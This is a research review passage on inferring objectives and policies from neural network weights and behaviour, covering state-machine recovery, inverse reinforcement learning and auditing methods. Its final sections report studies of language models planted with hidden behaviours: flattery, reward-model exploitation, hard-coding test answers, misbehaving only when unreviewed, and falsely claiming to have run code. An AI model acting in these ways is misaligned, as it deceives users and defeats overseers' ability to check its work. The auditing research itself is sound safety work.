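Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network and asked which game the network had learned to play. Astra had to answer in one reply, without running code. It was right about all four networks, which played simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got correct answers for the first three from a much smaller model, which took 46 to 65 minutes on each.

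The networks' weights are easier to read because each input weight belongs to one square of a grid and one labelled type of object, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to map which squares the first layer responds to most strongly. In the map for Breakout, the weights for the agent's position form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves.

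Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that another label was "reward targets". The prompt therefore identified which objects give reward. Willison's laptop model described Breakout as a game in which hitting bricks earns reward and missing the ball may bring a penalty. It could have produced this description from the label and general knowledge of Breakout, without finding an objective in the weights.

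### Recovering a state machine

With four networks and famous games, it is hard to tell whether a language model has worked out what a network does or just recognised the game. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) presents a test with exact answers. Each network in the test has 1,218 weights and plays a repeated game in which two players choose between two actions each round, such as cooperating and defecting.

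Each network implements a *state machine*, which consists of a list of states, an action for each state, and a rule for moving between states. The strategy tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two states.

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
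| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

Such a machine is a stored policy with a memory. Crayton wrote some machines directly into the weights, disguised others by rearranging and rescaling parts of the network, and trained a third group of networks to imitate a machine's play. Crayton then gave a mid-sized open model from DeepSeek only the weights and asked it to write down the machine without using tools.

To score an answer, Crayton ran the proposed machine and the network against all 1,024 possible sequences of ten opponent moves. Any difference in their actions counted as a failure. The language model succeeded in 62 of 66 replies, and in 61 of those its machine matched the original exactly, apart from how the states were numbered. For trained networks, it succeeded in all 18 replies, three for each of six machines. The two largest machines were left out because training had failed to reproduce them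 exactly.

As a baseline, Crayton used a search program that couldn't see the weights but could query the network for what it would do after a given sequence of moves. The program recovered 1 of 8 machines with 4 queries, 5 with 16, and all 8 with 256. Crayton notes that stronger methods of this kind exist. For networks this small, then, enough queries can recover everything the weights reveal, but the language model didn't need to run the network at all.

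### Reading a policy is easier than repairing it

Crayton also tested whether the language model could correct a policy. He changed the action that a good network takes in one state, which meant altering two weights, and asked the model to find the fault and fix it. To score the repair, he calculated the network's exact average payoff,

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i p_i\,(1-\delta)\sum_{t\ge 0}\delta^t A[a_t,o_t].$$

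Here $p_i$ is the probability of meeting opponent type $i$, $\delta = 0.9$ is the chance that the game continues after each round, and $A[a_t,o_t]$ is the payoff when the agent plays $a_t$ and the opponent plays $o_t$. A repair succeeded if it brought this value to within a billionth of the best possible value. It didn't have to restore the original weights, since several policies may be equally good.

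The model repaired the network in 4 of 18 replies and identified the first wrong move in 5, but did both in only 2. It typically changed one weight when the fault involved two. The problem was also hard for blind search, which repaired one of six networks after testing 10,000 changes to the weights.

The model's difficulty was probably in writing the weights rather than in finding a good policy. When Crayton described a game and its opponents and asked for the best policy as a state machine, the model found one in all 20 cases. When it had to write out every weight itself, it succeeded in 13.

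Takehi and colleagues had more success with a network that drives a simulated car. The network failed all 256 test episodes before Astra edited 3.5 per cent of its weights, and succeeded in all 1,024 episodes afterwards. But this was a single network, and Astra had a recording of one failed episode, while Crayton's model had to find the fault from only the weights and a description of the game.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, notes that Astra read raw weights without tools only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights, and wrote programs to analyse larger ones. It is unknown whether a language model could recover the full policy of a network with millions of weights the way Crayton's model did.

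### The payoffs are not in the machine

A researcher who recovers the state machine learns what the agent will do, but not what it gains by doing it. The networks that Crayton trained learned to copy a machine's moves and never received a payoff. In the tasks where payoffs mattered, the prompt contained them.

One can't work out the payoffs from the machine either. Suppose a network always defects, and its opponents choose their moves regardless of what it does. The table gives the network's payoffs in two different games.

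| Network's action | Game 1, opponent cooperates | Game 1, opponent defects | Game 2, opponent cooperates | Game 2, opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Always defecting is the best policy in both games, because defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does. The policy is therefore the same one-state machine in both, even though the network does best in the first game when its opponent cooperates and in the second when its opponent defects.

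### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the policy. In the five-square corridor, an agent that always walks right is acting optimally if the reward is 1 at square 5 and 0 at square 1. It is also acting optimally if the reward at square 1 is 0.8 or −1,000. Even from square 2, the square next to square 1, the reward at square 5 is worth 0.81 after discounting, so walking right remains optimal for any lower reward at square 1.

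Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition step by step. If the reward depends only on the current situation, the policy $\pi$ is optimal when

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V^{\pi}(s') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

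In words, no other action leads to a situation with a higher expected value. A reward of 0 everywhere always satisfies this condition, since every situation then has the same value and every policy is optimal.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. A simple version of this idea would limit the rewards at the two ends of the corridor to between −1 and 1, then maximise the total gap in value between stepping right and stepping left. If $x$ is the reward at square 1 and $y$ the reward at square 5, the gaps at squares 2, 3 and 4 add up to

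$$(0.81y - x) + 0.171y + 0.19y = 1.171y - x.$$

The maximum is at $y = 1$ and $x = -1$. The method finds the prize, but it also attributes to the agent a strong aversion to square 1 that was never part of its training. A penalty on large rewards could remove the aversion, but a penalty of $\lambda(|x| + |y|)$ works only if $\lambda$ is between 1 and 1.171. A weaker penalty leaves the aversion, and a stronger one also removes the prize.

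### A reward without a prize

Even the location of the prize is uncertain if rewards can depend on each step. *Potential shaping*, a method that Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation, with 0 for situations that end the episode, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path, all the added terms cancel except the one at the start. Every policy's total from a given square therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

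Let $\Phi$ be 0.81, 0.9 and 1 on squares 2, 3 and 4, which are the values of those squares under the original reward.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0 |

The shaped reward penalizes stepping left and gives nothing for reaching any square, including square 5. Both rewards rank all possible policies in the same order, so observing the agent in this corridor cannot distinguish one reward from the other.

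*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much each kind of information leaves undetermined about the reward, assuming unlimited data. An optimal policy determines very little. The corridor has six possible steps, and so six unknown rewards, but the policy provides only three inequalities, one for each square where it selects right over left.

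An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward. Suppose it chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, where $A(s,a)$ is the action's value minus the best action's value and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent avoids worse actions. With $\beta = 10$, it steps left from square 2 about 3 times in 10,000 if square 1 has no reward, and about 4 times in 100 if the reward there is 0.5. An observer who knows $\beta$ can tell these rewards apart, but still can't detect potential shaping, because it leaves $A(s,a)$ unchanged.

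### What a value table reveals

The action values determine much more. Skalse and colleagues prove that they fix the reward completely, except for how it is divided among the possible outcomes of a single action. In the corridor each step has only one outcome, so one can calculate its reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next square:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 0.9\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

For the step right from square 3, this gives $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. It gives 1 for the step right from square 4, which ends the episode, and 0 for the other four steps. A table of action values has no separate entry for the prize, but someone who knows the discount and where each step leads can recover the prize from the table.

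The calculation assumes that the values are consistent with one another, but a partly trained agent's values aren't. When the prize has moved to square 1 and the agent has visited each end once, only the two entries for steps that lead straight to an end are up to date. The formula correctly finds the new prize, but it also gives rewards that never existed, 0.171 for stepping from square 3 to square 4 and −0.171 for stepping from 3 to 2. Large networks only approximate their values, so a reward calculated from those values would contain similar errors.

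### Preferences or competence?

All these results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that the form of its mistakes is known. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption and treats a person's policy $\pi$ as the result of two unknowns, a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward into a policy. The observer knows the policy completely and must find a pair that satisfies $p(R) = \pi$.

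Any reward will do, given a suitable planner. At least three explanations fit an agent that always walks right.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 at square 5 | Chooses the best route |
| −1 at square 5 | Chooses the worst route |
| 0 everywhere | Walks right whatever the reward |

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. One can calculate the policy from any pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The third explanation is the policy plus a few lines of code, which puts it among the simplest. The second takes hardly more code than the first, since it only adds two minus signs. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

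"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

The third explanation would be absurd for a person, but it literally describes a network with a stored policy, which produces the same moves whatever reward anyone has in mind. Looking inside an agent can sometimes settle what its behaviour leaves open. In the Sokoban agent, for example, researchers found the procedure that builds the plans. But if a network contains only a table of moves, inspecting its weights gives the observer the same table they had already worked out from its behaviour.

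### Watching the agent in more environments

If the agent acts optimally, observing it in other environments narrows down its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh (2016) that observing optimal policies under all possible transition rules would determine the reward except for its scale and an added constant, which don't affect what is optimal.

Suppose a planner values the right-hand end of a corridor at 1 and the left-hand end at 0.5, and starts one step from the left. If the right-hand end is seven steps away, going there is worth $0.9^6 = 0.53$, so the planner walks right. At eight steps it is worth 0.48, so the planner walks left. An observer who lengthens the corridor until the planner changes direction learns that the left-hand prize is worth between 0.48 and 0.53.

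The same test is misleading if the policy is stored. An agent trained with these two prizes in the five-square corridor could earn the most reward with the rule "walk right". In longer corridors it would keep walking right, and the observer would conclude that it doesn't value the left-hand prize. That conclusion would be wrong about the training reward, and it wouldn't describe anything inside the agent either.

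An inferred reward can also fail in a new environment. If rewards may depend on both the step and its result, data from the corridor place no limit on the reward for a combination that never occurs there. If someone rebuilt the corridor so that stepping right from square 4 led to square 1, the inferred reward for that step could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. Assuming that the reward depends only on the square the agent reaches would avoid the problem here, but that assumption has to come from outside the data.

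### Is a goal just a useful prediction?

Another response is that an agent's objective is whatever objective best predicts its behaviour, so it doesn't have to be stored anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view of beliefs and desires, which he called the *intentional stance*. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a measure of how goal-directed an agent is towards an objective, based on how well one can predict its actions by assuming it optimises that objective.

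The predictive view has practical support. Brown and Young fitted scores to some of their maze agents' choices, and the scores predicted most of the held-out choices. On this view, the scores are the agents' preferences, and it would be a mistake to ask where they are stored.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such a measure can't be objective because it depends on which goals the researcher thought of and how precisely the researcher described them. A mouse that walks to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same walk fits all three. Several descriptions may predict the mouse's behavior equally well, in which case the measure captures how well a model fits the mouse rather than something in the mouse.

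Rajcic and Søgaard also raise some difficult cases. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore give an agent no credit for an objective it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that it isn't always clear what counts as affecting one. In another case, a second mouse competes for the cheese. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation can quickly become unmanageable.

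Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside networks, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The networks were simple classifiers that separated two groups of points, and the two tasks differed only in where the points lay, so neither task closely resembled a goal. The weights determine how each network classifies every point, so running the networks on a few examples would probably have distinguished the tasks. The probes may have missed information that the weights contained. Crayton's results with trained networks show that a better method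 can recover a complete policy from raw weights.

Their argument about behaviour is stronger and agrees with the results on inverse reinforcement learning, but it doesn't make every question about goals a matter of interpretation. For example, it is a fact about the network whether changing a number in channel 55 sends the mouse to a different square, and it is also a fact that a table of moves contains no such number.

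For a stored policy, the recovered rule can also predict behaviour better than any goal. During training in the corridor, "wants the prize" and "walks right" predict the same steps. If someone moves the prize to square 1, "wants the prize" predicts that the agent will turn round, but a researcher who has read the table of moves knows that it will keep walking right.

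## How can a method for finding objectives be tested?

The training reward is a poor standard for testing whether a method has found an agent's objective. Training penalised the Sokoban agent for every step, but *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* found that the values the agent uses to choose a route ignore the route's length. A test against the training reward would count a method as wrong for correctly reporting this.

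Researchers can instead rule out other explanations of what a method has found, or build agents whose objectives they already know.

### What a method may have found instead

A probe that can read the position of the cheese from a maze agent's activations doesn't show that the agent's objective is to reach the cheese, because the probe may only have recovered a fact about the picture. Bush and colleagues used baseline probes on the raw input in Sokoban. Such baselines can rule out this possibility, but only if the probed information is hard to read from the input, and in Craftax it was not.

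Another control is a network with the same architecture but random weights. In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose's probes did better than chance even on such a network, so training can explain only how much better they did on the trained one.

Neither control shows that the agent uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also stresses this limit of probing. To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers have to edit the activations and compare the effect with that of random edits of a similar size.

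An agent may use information about an object without pursuing that object. Colognese and Jose sketched a simple detector that compares how well probes can locate the cheese and a red gem, and predicts that the agent is pursuing whichever they locate better. The prediction was correct for the cheese-seeking agent. But an agent that avoided cheese would also need to know where the cheese was, so the detector can't distinguish seeking from avoiding. It also can't identify an agent that heads for the top-right corner, because the probes could locate that corner in every network.

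A method may also mistake a plan for the goal it serves. Researchers can test for this by blocking the planned route and leaving the target where it is. A representation of the plan should then change, while a representation of the goal should stay the same. This test works only if the agent can find another route, as the Sokoban agent usually can. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a bad plan, the agent tended to form a better one, which suggests that something besides the plan determines where the boxes should go.

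Researchers can test whether an agent pursues a goal only as a step towards another by making the first goal useless for reaching the second. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used this test with a key in a grid world. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the language model always collected it. When the researchers removed the door, the model still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

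The model therefore treats the key mainly as a means to an end, but still has a weak preference for the key itself. The test assumes that the model can tell when the key is useless. A habit of collecting keys, or a failure to notice that the door was gone, could produce the same numbers as a weak preference for keys.

Methods that compare weights can also pick up side effects of training. One control is to train a second copy of the agent on the old reward for equally long, and disregard any changes that both copies share. This would miss some side effects, because the new reward can change which situations the agent practises on. The corridor planner, for example, corrects its predictions about the left-hand squares only because the new reward sends it there. A stricter control would make the second copy practise on the same squares, still on the old reward.

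### Planting a reward

Researchers can test a method on a network whose objective they built in themselves, because they know what the method should find. Garriga-Alonso (2023) described such a plan in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about work in progress at FAR AI. The researchers would build toy networks that contained rewards, test whether probes could recover those rewards, and then try the probes on more realistic networks. They would use what they learned from the realistic networks to build better toy networks.

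How the first toy networks planned was very easy to see, but Garriga-Alonso came to think these networks were unrealistic. The new hypothesis was that a network would contain several candidate plans, each with an evaluation that a probe might detect. The next step was to train a network to play Sokoban, which led to the work of Taufeeque and colleagues. The results from the planted-reward networks appear to be unpublished.

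The closest published work plants algorithms rather than rewards in networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), which Garriga-Alonso co-authored, provides 86 small transformers that carry out known programs. An existing tool, Tracr, can translate a program directly into weights, but most of these weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to follow the same programs internally.

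They assigned each variable in a program to a part of the network, then compared the effects of swapping activations. Let $P(b)$ be the program's output on input $b$, and let $P_{v\leftarrow s}(b)$ be its output when variable $v$ takes the value it would have on another input, $s$. Define $N_{u\leftarrow s}(b)$ in the same way for part $u$ of the network. If $u_v$ is the part assigned to $v$, training pushes the network to satisfy

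$$N_{u_v\leftarrow s}(b) = P_{v\leftarrow s}(b),$$

and, for every part $u$ that has no variable assigned to it,

$$N_{u\leftarrow s}(b) = P(b).$$

Suppose the program is the corridor planner, with one variable that stores which end holds the prize. The prize is on the right in $b$ and on the left in $s$. Copying that variable from $s$ into $b$ makes the program walk left, so copying the matching activations should make the network walk left too. Copying any other activations should leave it walking right.

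An earlier training method imposed only the condition on assigned parts. Gupta and colleagues found that other parts of those networks still affected the output, so the networks didn't fully follow the planted program. Networks trained with both conditions passed every swap in the validation data. Replacing a part's activations with their average also affected the output only if the part was planted. But setting activations to zero in other parts changed the output. The planted descriptions may therefore not be completely accurate, although researchers widely consider zeroing an unreliable test.

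Known answers made it possible to compare methods that look for the parts of a network involved in a task. Two of these methods, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, had performed about equally well in earlier tests, which used answers that people had worked out by hand. On 16 of the InterpBench networks, ACDC was clearly better.

### Does success on a planted objective transfer?

Gupta and colleagues treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement. A method that fails on its small, single-task networks is unlikely to give accurate results on a large language model, but success on them is much weaker evidence that the method will work on a large model.

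A planted reward also has a definite location, which a learned preference may lack. Garriga-Alonso expected plans to come with evaluations, but in the Sokoban agent the strength of a path is both part of the plan and the preference for it. A probe trained to find a separate score could succeed on every network with a planted reward and still have nothing to find in this agent. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar case in mice, which represented their progress through a task without needing to represent the goal explicitly.

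Researchers can use a planted network to measure how often a method finds an objective that exists, but not how often it reports one that doesn't. To see why both rates matter, suppose half of the agents a researcher studies have a separate objective.

| Finds an objective that exists | Reports one that doesn't exist | Chance of an objective after a positive result | Chance of an objective after a null result |
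|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

The second method does as well as the first on the planted test, but its positive results are almost uninformative. The third might also find 90 per cent of planted objectives but only 30 per cent of those that arise in ordinary training. Its null results would then be far less informative than we would expect from the planted test.

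### Auditing games and the missing negative case

An *auditing game* tests a method on networks with and without the property the method is supposed to detect. A blue team claims to have a method, such as one for telling whether a network performs optimisation internally. A red team trains the networks and challenges the blue team to tell them apart. A judge makes sure the blue team relies on its method, because the team could often win just by watching what the networks do. If the blue team succeeds, the red team designs a harder test.

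The red team might begin with one network that plays chess well and another that makes random moves, then replace the random player with one that imitates a player who looks only a move or two ahead. To test a method meant to find objectives, the team could train a chess network to capture the queen instead of the king. These aims are correlated, so the method would need to be precise to tell them apart. The team could also train an agent to collect objects until a certain time and then behave randomly, to test whether the method detects how far ahead the objective extends.

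The researchers who proposed these games pointed out that the red team has to know which networks have the property, which is what the blue team's method is meant to find out. They suggest inferring it from behaviour, since a network that plays chess well probably performs some kind of optimisation. This is weak evidence. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network reached a grandmaster-level rating, but that did not settle whether it searches. It is even harder to be sure that a network lacks the property, because one that plays random moves does not need to optimise but might do so anyway.

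An agent with a stored policy is the ideal negative case for a method that looks for objectives. The corridor agent with a table of moves is such a case, and it passes the subtraction test from *Trying to isolate objectives* as easily as the planner does.

The Craftax agent with its goal-specific reflexes is a possible negative case among trained networks. But *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* inferred those reflexes partly from the failure of probes and edits, so using the agent to test probes and edits would be circular. The networks that Crayton wrote state machines into directly are safer negative cases because Crayton knew exactly what they contained, but their weights may differ from those of trained networks as much as Tracr's do. The training method behind InterpBench could in principle produce more natural examples, by training a network to follow a stored table internally.

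### Hidden objectives in language models

Auditors have played such games with language models that researchers trained to hide something. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game organised by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model's hidden objective was to exploit its reward model. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Its success rate was 35.5 per cent with ordinary chat and 58 per cent with a tool that generated varied texts for the model to continue. Tools that read or edit activations raised the rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models,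 which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The agent did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, averaging 22.2 per cent across tools.

The result of testing a method also depends on who interprets its output, because an auditor can miss good evidence that a tool finds. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

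Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. They caution that behaviours planted by such narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviours that develop naturally. Most of the planted secrets are behaviours, and finding a behaviour doesn't show that an objective lies behind it. Shenoy and colleagues had this problem with a similar model. Its adapter produced reports of individual behaviours but never of the purpose that connected them.

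Matched controls make it easier to see what a method detects. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models in each pair. The researchers then trained both models on open examples of the bad behaviour, updating a random 5 per cent of the weights. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour then showed it more strongly than its control. If they updated too few weights, neither model learned the behaviour, and if they updated too many, both did.

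Kane and colleagues also tested an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. They compared the behaviour that a model learned with a fraction $p$ of the adjustable weights to what it learned with all of them:

$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all of them}}.$$

With $p$ at 5 per cent, $R$ was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0 for two control behaviours, angrily attacking the user and recommending hard drugs. An auditor must already suspect a behaviour to use the method, and the researchers did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also can't be used to distinguish a stored response from one that serves an objective, since either might make the behaviour easier to learn.

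### What a null result means

The methods for finding objectives make different assumptions about the policy, so a failure to find one doesn't always mean the same thing.

| Method | What it assumes about the policy | What a null result means |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The agent represents its objective in its activations, in a form that the researcher guessed and a simple classifier can read | The objective may be absent, present only in the weights, or in another form |
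| Activation editing | Separable activations determine what the agent pursues | The agent may have no such activations, or the edit may have been in the wrong place or of the wrong size |
| Weight comparison | The agent computes its policy from an objective in its weights, and retraining changes little else; subtraction also assumes a roughly linear effect | Very little, because a planner and a stored policy can both produce it |
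| Weight reading | Nothing, if the aim is to recover the policy; finding an objective requires one in the weights | If the reader can explain the whole policy without an objective, it is probably stored; otherwise the reader may have missed something |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The policy is optimal for some reward, or departs from it in a known way; it may be stored or computed | Some reward always fits a single policy, so failure shows up as wrong predictions in new environments, which may mean that the policy is stored or that the assumed rewards or mistakes are wrong |
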